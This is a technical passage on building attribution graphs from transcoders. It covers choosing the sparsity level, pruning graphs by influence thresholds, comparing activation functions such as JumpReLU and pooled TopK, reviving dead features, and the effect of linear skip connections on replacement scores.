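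For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true number of concepts per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking L0 indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Features that blend concepts have some of those concepts in common, so their directions are more similar. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen with this method was also the one at which a simple classifier using autoencoder features best detected known concepts. The researchers conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

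That conclusion applies more directly to PLTs than to CLTs, even though CLTs often have 10 or fewer active features per layer. A CLT feature also writes to later layers, so with 10 active features per layer, the reconstruction of layer 20 can use up to 200. A PLT with 10 active features has to reconstruct its layer's whole output from those 10.

An easy precaution is to begin training with too many active features and tighten the limit gradually. In the synthetic data, an autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct 11 during training still learned the right concepts, whereas one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. Zhuo and colleagues take this approach with their CLTs, lowering the total number of active features from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training.

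### Pruning a graph step by step

Even with a well-chosen L0, an unpruned graph contains far more than anyone can read, and most of it has little to do with the output. The features active on a token describe everything the MLP layers are doing there, including work that is useful only for predicting other tokens. The pruning algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published removes nodes first and then edges:

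1. Calculate the influence of every node on the output, as defined in the previous section. If the graph includes several candidate next tokens, average over them, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.
2. Rank the nodes by influence. Go down the list, adding up influence, until the running total reaches 80% of the sum for all nodes. Delete everything below that point.
3. Rescale the remaining edges so that each node's inputs again sum to one, and recalculate influence on the smaller graph.
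4. Give each edge a score, equal to its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output.
5. Rank the edges by score and keep the highest ones until they account for 98% of the total. Delete the rest.

The edge score needs both factors because an edge can supply nearly all of a node's input and still be unimportant if the node barely affects the output.

With these default thresholds, pruning usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on prompt length. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

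The pruning threshold sets how much of the nodes' summed influence to keep, so a graph pruned at 80% may not explain 80% of the output. Suppose the output receives 5 units from feature F, 3 from G, 1 from H and 1 from an error node, and that all three features get their input from a single token. The token has an influence of 0.9, because every path except the error node's leads back to it. The features have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the error node has 0.1, for a total of 1.9. The total exceeds 1 because influence that passes from the token through a feature is counted at both nodes. At a threshold of 90%, the token, F and G survive. H's contribution then counts as error, and the replacement score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At 80%, only the token and F survive, and the score drops to 0.5. Real graphs have thousands of nodes and change more smoothly, but the threshold and the score are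 still different quantities, and a reader needs to know both.

Ameisen and colleagues give the full trade-off for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts remove many nodes with little loss of completeness. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 25 nodes removed for each hundredth lost. Between 137 and 55 nodes the rate is about 6 per hundredth, and between 55 and 27 it is just over 2. On this prompt, a threshold of 0.9 looks better than the default for someone willing to read 137 nodes, while the default sacrifices completeness to give other readers a smaller graph. The replacement score probably falls faster than completeness, because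 it multiplies along each path.

The same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes. Mazur and colleagues reused the 80% and 98% thresholds on image models, where they reduced the number of nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the number of edges by about 10. The reduction was limited partly because the graphs were already compact, since the researchers had expanded only the most influential nodes and merged each feature's copies at different positions. How evenly influence is distributed also matters. Graphs that explained text features started out smaller than those for image features but were larger after pruning, because a few nodes carried much of the influence in the image graphs but not in the text graphs. A fixed threshold keeps a fixed share of influence, so a reader who can manage only 100 nodes has to set the number of nodes and see what share of influence they keep.

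For long prompts, even building the full graph takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a variant that starts from the output and repeatedly traces back from the most influential nodes found so far, until it reaches a set number of nodes. Any node it has not yet traced counts as error.

### How pruned nodes count as error

Lindsey and colleagues merge a removed feature into the error node at its layer and position before they take absolute values and rescale the edges.

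Removed features are merged into the error nodes before absolute values are taken, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. If a removed feature contributed +3 to a later node and the error node contributed −2, the merged error node contributes +1. Kept separate, they would count as 5 units of error. Two groups that both count pruned nodes as error can therefore report different scores for the same pruned graph if only one of them merges before taking absolute values.

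Merging first is more lenient, and it could occasionally raise the score when the deleted feature mainly cancelled out an error. That increase isn't necessarily wrong, because if a feature does little except correct a transcoder error at the same position, a reader loses nothing by not seeing either of them.

### Training denser than the final graph

Sparser training and heavier pruning both reduce the number of nodes, so a practitioner can get a graph of a given size from a very sparse transcoder with no pruning, a dense one with almost everything pruned, or something in between. To compare these options, Lindsey and colleagues took CLTs of the same design, trained at different sparsity levels, and pruned the graphs from each one to various degrees. They then compared replacement scores at the same final size, counting pruned features as error.

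An intermediate sparsity level worked better than either extreme. The researchers estimate that the L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of active features per token in the finished graph, with pruning removing the rest.

They don't give a reason, but a likely one is that pruning can use information that isn't available during training. The transcoder is trained to choose the features that best reconstruct the entire MLP output, regardless of how the model later uses that output. Pruning happens after the prompt and the output are known, so it can keep a feature that writes a small vector but has a large effect on the answer, and drop one that writes a large vector but has no effect. If the transcoder is too sparse, the small but important feature may never be active. If it is too dense, the influence is probably spread over so many features that no small subset accounts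 for much of it.

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues roughly fit this rule. Their L0 is 88 or 235, and pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold, which leaves about 9 or 24 nodes per token.

For example, if a reader is willing to look at 20 feature nodes per token, the rule suggests training with an L0 between 100 and 200 over all layers. A 20-token prompt would then have 2,000 to 4,000 active features before pruning and 400 afterwards.

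Where to aim in that range depends partly on the model's depth. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the range is about 8 to 17 features per layer, and any value in it is reasonable. For the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, it is only 3 to 6 per layer, most of which is below anything Zhuo and colleagues tested and close to the level where blended features become a concern. I would avoid the low end of the range for that model.

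 Aiming for 200 is the safer choice for a model that deep.

An L0 that is too high is also easier to correct for than one that is too low. If the graphs from a transcoder with an L0 of 200 are too big, the reader can prune more, but pruning can't recover an important feature that a transcoder with an L0 of 50 has missed.

The estimate is limited because it comes mainly from CLTs with one activation function on GPT-2, and it optimises the replacement score, which doesn't measure whether the features are clear. Someone using a different model could repeat the comparison with little compute by training at two or three sparsity levels and pruning each set of graphs to the same size.

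Comparing the scores before and after pruning also helps show whether lost influence comes from pruning or from the transcoder. Suppose the replacement score is 0.62 for the unpruned graph and 0.45 after pruning to 400 nodes. Pruning accounts for the 0.17 difference, and keeping more nodes would recover some of it. The other 0.38 was in error nodes before pruning, and reducing it requires a better transcoder.

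## Choosing the activation function and sharing the budget between layers

Once a practitioner has a target L0, the activation function determines how training reaches it and which features are active on each token. Some functions fix the number of active features exactly, while with others the number depends on training. In a transcoder that covers many layers, the function also determines whether every layer has the same number of active features.

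### Five functions on one small example

The encoder gives each feature a number, called its pre-activation, and the activation function sets most of these numbers to zero. Suppose a layer has four features with pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) on some token. The oldest choice, ReLU, removes only the negative ones:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which gives (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0)

This leaves too many features active, so ReLU needs a sparsity penalty, traditionally λ times the sum of the activations. That penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. If a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others, and its correct activation is a, training chooses the activation x that minimises (a − x)² + λx. The minimum is at x = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 an activation of 3.0 shrinks to 2.8. In an attribution graph, the missing 0.2 ends up in an error node. *Scaling and evaluating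 sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) confirmed this shrinkage by re-optimising the activations of trained autoencoders while keeping the same features active, and the activations of ReLU autoencoders rose on average. The tanh penalty from the previous section avoids most of the shrinkage.

ReLU has another weakness, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jumping Ahead*. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when its concept is absent. Lowering the encoder's constant offset removes these false positives, but it lowers the correct activations by the same amount. JumpReLU solves this with a separate learned threshold θ for each feature:

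JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

With thresholds of (1.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.3), the example becomes (3.0, 0, 0.4, 0). The feature at 1.2 is inactive and the one at 0.4 is active because their thresholds differ.

Thresholds are hard to train because their gradient is almost always zero. A tiny change in a threshold θ affects the output only when a pre-activation lies exactly at θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial gradient of −θ/ε whenever the pre-activation falls within a window of width ε around θ. Averaging this gradient over many tokens estimates how the expected loss changes with the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide.

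TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language-model autoencoders, needs neither a penalty nor a threshold:

TopK(z) = z if z is among the k largest, otherwise 0

For k = 2, the example becomes (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). Every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is.

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens. Suppose a second token has pre-activations (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −1.0). With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. This leaves three active features on the first token and one on the second. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that a trained autoencoder used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A single prompt at inference has no such batch, so the model keeps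 values above a threshold estimated from training batches instead of ranking them.

Zhuo and colleagues pool across layers instead of tokens, a method they call Cross-Layer TopK. For each token, it ranks the features of all L layers together and keeps the L × k with the highest scores:

score = max(z, 0) × ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors across all the layers it writes to. If the second vector above belongs to the same token at the next layer, and every ‖d‖ is 1, the first layer again gets three features and the second gets one. If the feature with activation 0.3 has ‖d‖ = 2, its score is 0.6, so it replaces the feature with activation 0.4. Its activation stays at 0.3 because the score only affects which features are selected.

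| Function | L0 | What to tune | At inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Emerges from training | Penalty strength and shape | Same function |
| JumpReLU | Emerges from training | Penalty, window width, starting thresholds | Same function |
| TopK in each layer | Exact for every token and layer | k | Same function |
| BatchTopK | Exact on average in training | k and the threshold estimate | Thresholds, so L0 can drift |
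| Pooled TopK | Exact total for every token, varies by layer | Total k | Same function, but it needs every layer's input |

The TopK variants also need settings for the losses that revive dead features, but those usually take less tuning than a sparsity penalty.

A trained TopK dictionary works with fewer active features than it had in training, but not with many more. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error fell slightly and then rose substantially. Using the wrong activation function is even worse. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a Llama transcoder released without a stated activation function had an FVU of 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU.

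Ranking also means that a TopK feature can become inactive because other features' pre-activations rose, and no edge in an attribution graph represents this dependence. JumpReLU avoids this problem because a feature is active when its own input exceeds its threshold, and the edges into the feature account for that input. With pooled TopK, the competing features may be in later layers. This is harmless when building a graph, since the researcher first records every layer's input from the original model. But a replacement model running on its own reaches layer 3 before it has computed the input to layer 30, so it cannot apply the pooled ranking directly.

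### Dead features and the losses that revive them

A feature that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) distinguish two causes in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. A feature's pre-activation may be negative on every input, or it may be positive but never large enough to rank among the top k. In JumpReLU, the equivalent of the second cause is a positive pre-activation that never exceeds the feature's threshold.

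Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in autoencoders trained without countermeasures. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard autoencoders for three layers of Qwen3-8B had between 61% and 83% dead features when trained without an auxiliary loss. Larger dictionaries for the same model had almost no dead features when trained with an auxiliary loss.

The usual remedy for TopK is AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead features to predict what the active ones missed:

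AuxK loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the reconstruction error y − ŷ, and ê is a prediction of e that uses only the dead features with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. The loss has a small weight, usually 1/32. Gao and colleagues combined this loss with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, only 7% of the features were dead.

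AuxK usually applies ReLU to the dead features first, so a feature with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. In experiments on synthetic data, Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly prevented features from dying during training and did little for those that started with permanently negative pre-activations. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU inside AuxK with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative signal through. This change restored the gradient in a synthetic test.

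For JumpReLU, Anthropic uses a pre-activation loss, which directly raises the pre-activations of inactive features:

pre-activation loss = λₚ Σ max(θᵢ − zᵢ, 0) × ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty also applies to negative pre-activations. In the JumpReLU example, the fourth feature has a pre-activation of −0.5 and a threshold of 0.3, so with ‖d‖ = 1 it adds 0.8λₚ. The coefficient has to be tiny because almost every feature is inactive on any given token, and each inactive feature adds to the sum. Anthropic uses 0.000003.

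However, this loss ignores whether a feature would help the reconstruction. It can raise a useless feature's pre-activation until the feature activates occasionally and no longer counts as dead. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this can give a false impression of improvement. Having fewer dead features is therefore an improvement only if FVU or the replacement score also improves. AuxK should be less prone to this problem because its gradient depends on the remaining error, but nobody has compared the two losses on this point.

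Good starting values keep many features from dying. Simon and colleagues trace the worst cases to activations whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. A feature whose encoder direction points away from this average then has a negative pre-activation on every input. Subtracting the average from the activations fixes this. The problem was severe in models of proteins and images, but it was possible to train without dead features on every language model they tested. Anthropic instead sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features are active on each token at the start, and the sparsity penalty then reduces this number.

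Papers also define "dead" differently. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and Zhuo and colleagues after about 8.2 million. A feature for a very rare concept could go that long without activating and still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of how often each feature activates, which gives earlier warning than waiting for the feature to stop activating completely.

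### Aiming a penalty at a target

Because L0 is hard to predict from λ, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, use a penalty built around a target T:

penalty = λ × (2/T) × (L0 − T)²

An ordinary penalty of λ × L0 adds λ to the loss for each extra active feature, whatever the current L0. The quadratic penalty adds about 4λ × (L0/T − 1), which is 4λ when L0 is twice the target T and zero when L0 equals T. An extra feature nearly always reduces the reconstruction error a little, so training must settle at an L0 above T, where this reduction equals the added penalty.

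This is why L0 stalled at 452 in the JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained with a target of 360. At an L0 of 452, the penalty is about 1.02λ, roughly a quarter of its value at 720. A larger λ would bring L0 closer to the target, but they found that many features die if L0 falls too quickly. They raised λ gradually over the first quarter of training and still needed repeated runs to tune it.

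McDougall and colleagues generally use JumpReLU with this penalty for single layers. For dictionaries that span several layers, they typically train with BatchTopK and then convert to JumpReLU, setting the thresholds so that each feature is active as often as it was in training. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features per batch, which lets them use faster code on their hardware.

### Comparisons on GPT-2 and Llama

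Autoencoder studies don't rank these functions consistently. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports explained variance of 0.681 for TopK and 0.680 for BatchTopK at 32 active features per token on a layer of Llama-3.1 8B, so letting the number of active features vary between tokens doesn't always help.

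Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders on replacement score against L0, which matters more for circuit tracing. On GPT-2, JumpReLU CLTs scored best and ReLU CLTs were slightly behind, both with the tanh penalty. TopK also did well and needed less tuning, because the researchers could set L0 directly. For PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK performed about equally. On Llama 3.2 1B, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK were all similar, so JumpReLU's advantage on GPT-2 is small at best and may not carry over to other models.

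Their TopK CLTs picked the same number of features in every layer. They had also begun testing a ranking of features across all layers, which was competitive in early results.

### Four methods on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues tested pooling more thoroughly. They trained four CLTs of equal size for Qwen3-8B-Base, each on 3.2 billion tokens. BatchTopK in this comparison pools over both layers and tokens. The replacement and completeness scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

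| Method | L0 over all layers | FVU | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Pooled BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Pooled TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Pooled TopK has the lowest FVU and the highest scores. It differs from per-layer TopK only in the pooling, so comparing these two methods gives the cleanest comparison in the table. The share of influence from error nodes fell from 0.423 to 0.383, about 9%, while FVU fell by only 2%. This difference may arise because FVU weights all layers equally, although some affect the output more than others. Shorter paths don't explain it, because the relation between the two scores implies an average path length of roughly four steps for all of these methods. The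 scores have no error margins, so the gaps between the three lower replacement scores may not mean much.

The pooled BatchTopK result probably reflects the thresholds used at inference more than BatchTopK itself. During training it had an L0 of 360 and an FVU of 26.98%, the lowest of all. At inference, when thresholds replaced the ranking, L0 fell to 289 and FVU rose to 29.04%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how they set each feature's threshold, which is the average, over training batches, of the feature's smallest activation that survived the ranking. The average excludes batches in which the feature never survived, so it covers only the batches where the feature was most active.

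Suppose the real cutoff is 0.4 in every batch, and a rare feature appears once in each of three batches, with activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Its threshold becomes their average, about 1.17. On new text, an activation of 1.0 would then be set to zero although it is well above 0.4.

Bussmann and colleagues avoid this bias by using a single threshold for all features, based on the smallest surviving activation in the whole batch. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same procedure. A single threshold on the pooled scores might have preserved much of the training result, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't report trying one. Anyone who uses BatchTopK should measure L0 again on held-out text after setting the thresholds.

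### Where the pooled features go

Pooling the budget helps because some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With 10 active features in every layer, FVU was between about 5% and 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. When the ranking covered all layers, most of layers 10 to 22 got between 12 and 14 features, peaking at 14.36 in layer 16. The last layers got progressively fewer, down to 0.90 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its FVU under equal allocation.

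Difficulty isn't the only factor, since layer 3 was easy to reconstruct but still got 13.8 features. A CLT feature in an early layer can write to every later layer, so it can reduce the error in many places at once. The last layers need few features of their own because earlier features already write to them.

The reallocation lowered FVU in 27 layers and raised it in the last nine. The largest drop was 2.0 percentage points, in layer 1, and the largest rise was 2.2 points, in layer 35. In the difficult layers 15 to 19, FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Error nodes should therefore account for less of a traced circuit in the middle of the model, but slightly more near the output.

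JumpReLU can also shift features between layers, because its penalty depends only on the total across layers. The resulting pattern was similar but varied more, from 1.35 features in one layer to 28.49 in layer 16. Even so, its reconstruction was worse than pooled TopK's in every layer.

### Why JumpReLU did so differently in the two studies

Dead features, which made up 41.2% of the JumpReLU CLT's dictionary, probably account for less than half of the FVU gap between JumpReLU and pooled TopK. According to the scaling laws in the previous section, pooled TopK with 452 active features would have an FVU of about 26.3%. Shrinking its dictionary to 58.8% of its size, the share of features that were alive in the JumpReLU CLT, would raise that to about 28.6%, compared with JumpReLU's 32.17%. The rest of the gap may come from features that were alive but poorly trained.

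The reason JumpReLU still came second on replacement is less clear. Zhuo and colleagues point to its extra active features, but that explanation has the limits described earlier. Its lead over per-layer TopK is also only 0.012, which could be due to chance on 100 prompts. A fairer test would train both at the same L0, or prune their graphs to the same number of nodes. JumpReLU's lead should then disappear if the extra features are responsible for it.

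The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lindsey and colleagues ranked CLTs by replacement score and compared JumpReLU mainly with TopK applied in each layer. JumpReLU also had a better replacement score than per-layer TopK in the Qwen experiment, though with 26% more active features. The Qwen experiment also found that JumpReLU had a much worse FVU and that a pooled method beat it on every measure.

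The penalties also differed. Lindsey and colleagues used a carefully tuned tanh penalty, whereas Zhuo and colleagues combined the quadratic penalty from *Gemma Scope 2* with Anthropic's pre-activation loss. These details matter a great deal for JumpReLU. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the original version can train for a billion tokens before L0 responds much to the coefficient. L0 responds much sooner in Anthropic's version, which uses the tanh penalty and lets the artificial gradient reach all the parameters instead of only the thresholds. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives another reason to suspect the training recipe. It compared two JumpReLU autoencoders trained with different recipes on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and removing single features did far more damage with one than with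 the other.

Differences between the models may also matter, since GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Qwen3-8B-Base has 36. Badly matched settings can leave many features dead, and many were dead on Qwen. JumpReLU is probably easy to get wrong on a large model. It is still unknown whether a well-tuned version would match pooled TopK there.

### Features that are only on or off

All the functions so far allow an active feature to take any positive value. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried restricting each feature's activation to 0 or 1. After TopK, they set every remaining activation to 1, which turns (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0). They did this because many features have a clear meaning only when strongly active. For example, one feature in a transcoder for the small model SmolLM2-135M activated strongly on documentation inside Python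 code, but weakly on all sorts of other text.

Binary features would be attractive for attribution graphs because the direct route between two of them at the same position would have the same strength in every prompt, apart from normalisation.

When every feature counted equally, the binary transcoders scored as well as or better than ordinary ones on automated interpretability, across all tested layers and sparsity levels. But their predictions were less accurate, and some of their features were active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary transcoder for that layer was active on more than 10%. The extremely frequent features were mostly uninterpretable. When the researchers weighted features by how often they activate, the ordinary transcoders often scored higher.

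The weighted result is more relevant to circuit tracing because a feature that is active on half of all tokens appears about ten times in the unpruned graph of a 20-token prompt. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features scored higher even after weighting (0.801 against 0.658 on fuzzing), but that comparison comes from a single training run. Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

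### What speaks for each choice

Pooled TopK is the best-supported choice for a CLT on a deep model. It reaches the target L0 without a search, assigns features to the layers that need them and had the highest replacement score in the only large comparison. The exact L0 also makes fast training code simpler, because the number of features to decode is known in advance. Zhuo and colleagues reduced the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, though their baseline was the same CLT divided less efficiently between processors, not JumpReLU. The main reservation is that the evidence comes from one model and one research group.

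TopK in each layer is the natural starting point for PLTs, which researchers can train one layer at a time. It matched JumpReLU on GPT-2 and takes less tuning. After a first run with the same k in every layer, researchers can give harder layers a larger k. The Qwen CLT's allocation would not suit a PLT, because the CLT's last layers rely on features from earlier layers, which a PLT's layers cannot do.

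JumpReLU suits someone who can do several training runs, or who needs a replacement model that runs layer by layer without ranking features. It also allows a direct penalty on features that activate too often. McDougall and colleagues used this penalty to eliminate autoencoder features active on more than 10% of tokens. The tanh penalty is the safer starting point, since JumpReLU did best with it on GPT-2.

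BatchTopK suits text where some tokens need many more features than others, if its thresholds preserve L0 on new text. ReLU with a tanh penalty is a reasonable baseline, but it needs about as much tuning as JumpReLU and did slightly worse on GPT-2.

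## Deciding whether to add a linear skip connection

A plain transcoder has to build its whole prediction from the features that the activation function leaves active. A skip transcoder also has the always-active linear map from the first section, which doesn't count towards L0. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, give this formula for a skip transcoder with TopK:

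f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder matrices, called E and D in the earlier formulas, W_skip is the skip connection's matrix, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Paulo and Belrose start W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially predicts that average for every token. Training then updates the features and the skip together. Because the sparsity constraint limits only the features, training tends to reserve them for what a linear map can't do.

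A linear skip connection adds very few weights to a transcoder and no nodes to the graph. The PLTs that Lindsey and colleagues trained for GPT-2 have 131,072 features per layer, and the model's vectors have 768 dimensions, so each transcoder's encoder and decoder together hold about 201 million weights. A skip adds 768 × 768, or about 590,000, which is 0.3% more. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the skip helps the graph explain more of the output and whether a reader can still follow the graph.

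### What a few features cannot reproduce

Suppose k features are active on a token, and a change Δx in the input is small enough that the same features stay active. The prediction then changes by

Δŷ = W₂ᴬ W₁ᴬ Δx

where the superscript A means that only the rows and columns for active features remain. The product of these two matrices has rank k at most. With k = 32 in a 768-dimensional model, the prediction can move in only 32 directions, and there are at least 736 independent directions in which the input can change without any effect on it. Other tokens activate other features, so the transcoder as a whole covers far more directions, but the limit applies to each token separately.

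A real MLP layer has no such limit. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose note that an MLP with ReLU neurons also acts as a linear map within each region of its input space, but one of relatively high rank. They proposed the skip transcoder for this reason. With the skip, the change in the prediction is

Δŷ = (W₂ᴬ W₁ᴬ + W_skip) Δx

and the rank can be as high as 768.

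The limit is most harmful when part of the layer's behaviour is linear. Suppose a layer only added 0.3x to the residual stream. A feature's activation can't be negative, so each of the 768 dimensions would need one feature for positive values and another for negative ones. One of each pair would be active on nearly every token, so the transcoder would need about 768 active features for a computation that W_skip can reproduce exactly with none.

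McDougall and colleagues give a related reason for using skips in *Gemma Scope 2*. A concept can be spread over several layers, with each MLP layer carrying it forward or rotating it slightly. If a linear map captures these changes, the features can mainly represent what is new or nonlinear at each layer, which should make the attributions cleaner.

### Reconstruction and interpretability scores

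Linear skip connections improve reconstruction. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that transcoders with a skip had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders and were no less interpretable. McDougall and colleagues found that skips lowered FVU at a given L0 for both PLTs and CLTs. In their CLTs, each skip maps a layer's MLP input to the output of the same layer, so only the features write across layers.

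The benefit extends to predictions, at least when a single layer is replaced. On Gemma 2 2B, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders increased the model's loss by 1.60% and skip transcoders by 0.53%. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the skip, since the two designs also take different inputs. But on Pythia-160m, transcoders without a skip hurt predictions more than autoencoders did at the same L0, so the reversed order on Gemma suggests that the skip helped.

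A small percentage increase in loss can still mean a large drop in ability. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160m with a skip transcoder, using 32 active features, the model's loss rose to that of an early checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. This estimate is rough because loss doesn't fall steadily across checkpoints.

The interpretability result applies only to the transcoder's features. Detection and fuzzing test whether a judge can predict when a feature activates, so they leave out the skip, which has no activations to predict. They show that adding a skip doesn't make the remaining features harder to describe, but they can't show whether the transcoder as a whole is as readable as before, because the skip now computes part of its output.

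Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also expected skip transcoders to improve circuit analysis, but they didn't build any circuits to find out.

### Replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by comparing the replacement scores of PLTs with and without a skip. They had reason to expect the skip to help. If a feature writes the direction d, the next layer's skip reads it and writes W_skip · d, so the feature also has an "effective decoder" at that layer and, through further skips, at later ones. A PLT with skips might therefore get some of the benefit of a CLT's cross-layer decoders with a fraction of the compute.

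The results differed between the two models:

| Skip PLT compared with plain PLT | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at equal L0 | Lower | Lower |
| Replacement score at equal reconstruction error | Lower | Lower |
| Replacement score at equal L0 | Generally lower, except at very high sparsity | Higher |

The last row matters most to a practitioner, who wants to explain as much of the output as possible with a fixed number of features. FVU isn't enough to decide whether to add a skip connection because, as the second row shows, a skip transcoder in both models needs a lower reconstruction error than a plain one to reach the same replacement score. Adding the skip connection reduced the error enough to make up for this on Llama, but usually not on GPT-2.

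Lindsey and colleagues concluded that skip PLTs are not a clear improvement and don't capture the benefit of CLTs, which still did better on both models. But a skip helped one weight-sharing variant of the CLT, so a linear map isn't always harmful in a graph.

With only two models, it is hard to say which result is typical. The difference could come from model size, how linear the MLP layers are, or how well the transcoders were trained.

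### How a skip passes errors on

The gap between reconstruction and replacement probably arises because the two measures count the skip's output differently. Reconstruction error compares the final prediction with the true MLP output, so everything the skip writes counts as explained. In an attribution graph, the skip only passes contributions from earlier nodes to later ones. Contributions from tokens and features count as explained, but those from earlier error nodes still count as error. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skips amplify earlier errors in this way, although they did not measure the effect separately.

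A small example shows how a perfect reconstruction can lower the score. Suppose layer 2 receives 2 units from a token, 2 from a feature F1 and 2 from an error node at layer 1. The layer 2 MLP outputs 4 units. The output node reads all 10 units, 6 from the residual stream and 4 from the MLP. A second feature, F2, is in layer 2 and reads only F1, which reads only the token.

With a plain transcoder, F2 supplies 3.5 of the MLP's 4 units and the remaining 0.5 becomes a new error node. Now add a skip that multiplies its input by 0.5. It turns the 6 incoming units into 3, F2 supplies the last unit, and there is no new error. But the skip's 3 units include 1 from the token, 1 from F1 and 1 from the earlier error node, and each of these joins the direct edge from its source:

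| Source of the output node's input | Plain | With skip |
|---|---|---|
| Token, direct | 2 | 3 |
| F1, direct | 2 | 3 |
| F2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Error at layer 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New error at layer 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replacement score | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The reconstruction at layer 2 is now exact, but the error share has risen from 0.25 to 0.30 because the skip connection removed 0.5 units of new error and passed on 1 unit of old error. Completeness has fallen from 0.87 to 0.80.

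A skip is more useful when the earlier layers are already well explained, because less error reaches the layer. If the earlier error had supplied 1 of the 6 incoming units and F1 had supplied 3, both designs would score 0.85. With 0.5 units from the error and 3.5 from F1, the design with the skip would score 0.925 and the one without it 0.90.

It also depends on what F2 reads. In the example, F2 ignores the earlier error completely, so replacing most of its output with the skip replaces a clean path with a partly unexplained one. If F2 instead drew equally on the token, F1 and the error, the plain graph would score 0.63 and the skip graph 0.67. The general rule is that a skip raises the replacement score when

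error passed on < new error removed + error that the displaced features would have carried

A feature responds to its input along only one direction, so it can miss most of an error vector. A skip connection is a dense linear map and doesn't filter the error this way. If real features are this selective, skips will tend to look worse than their reconstruction error suggests, as they did on both models.

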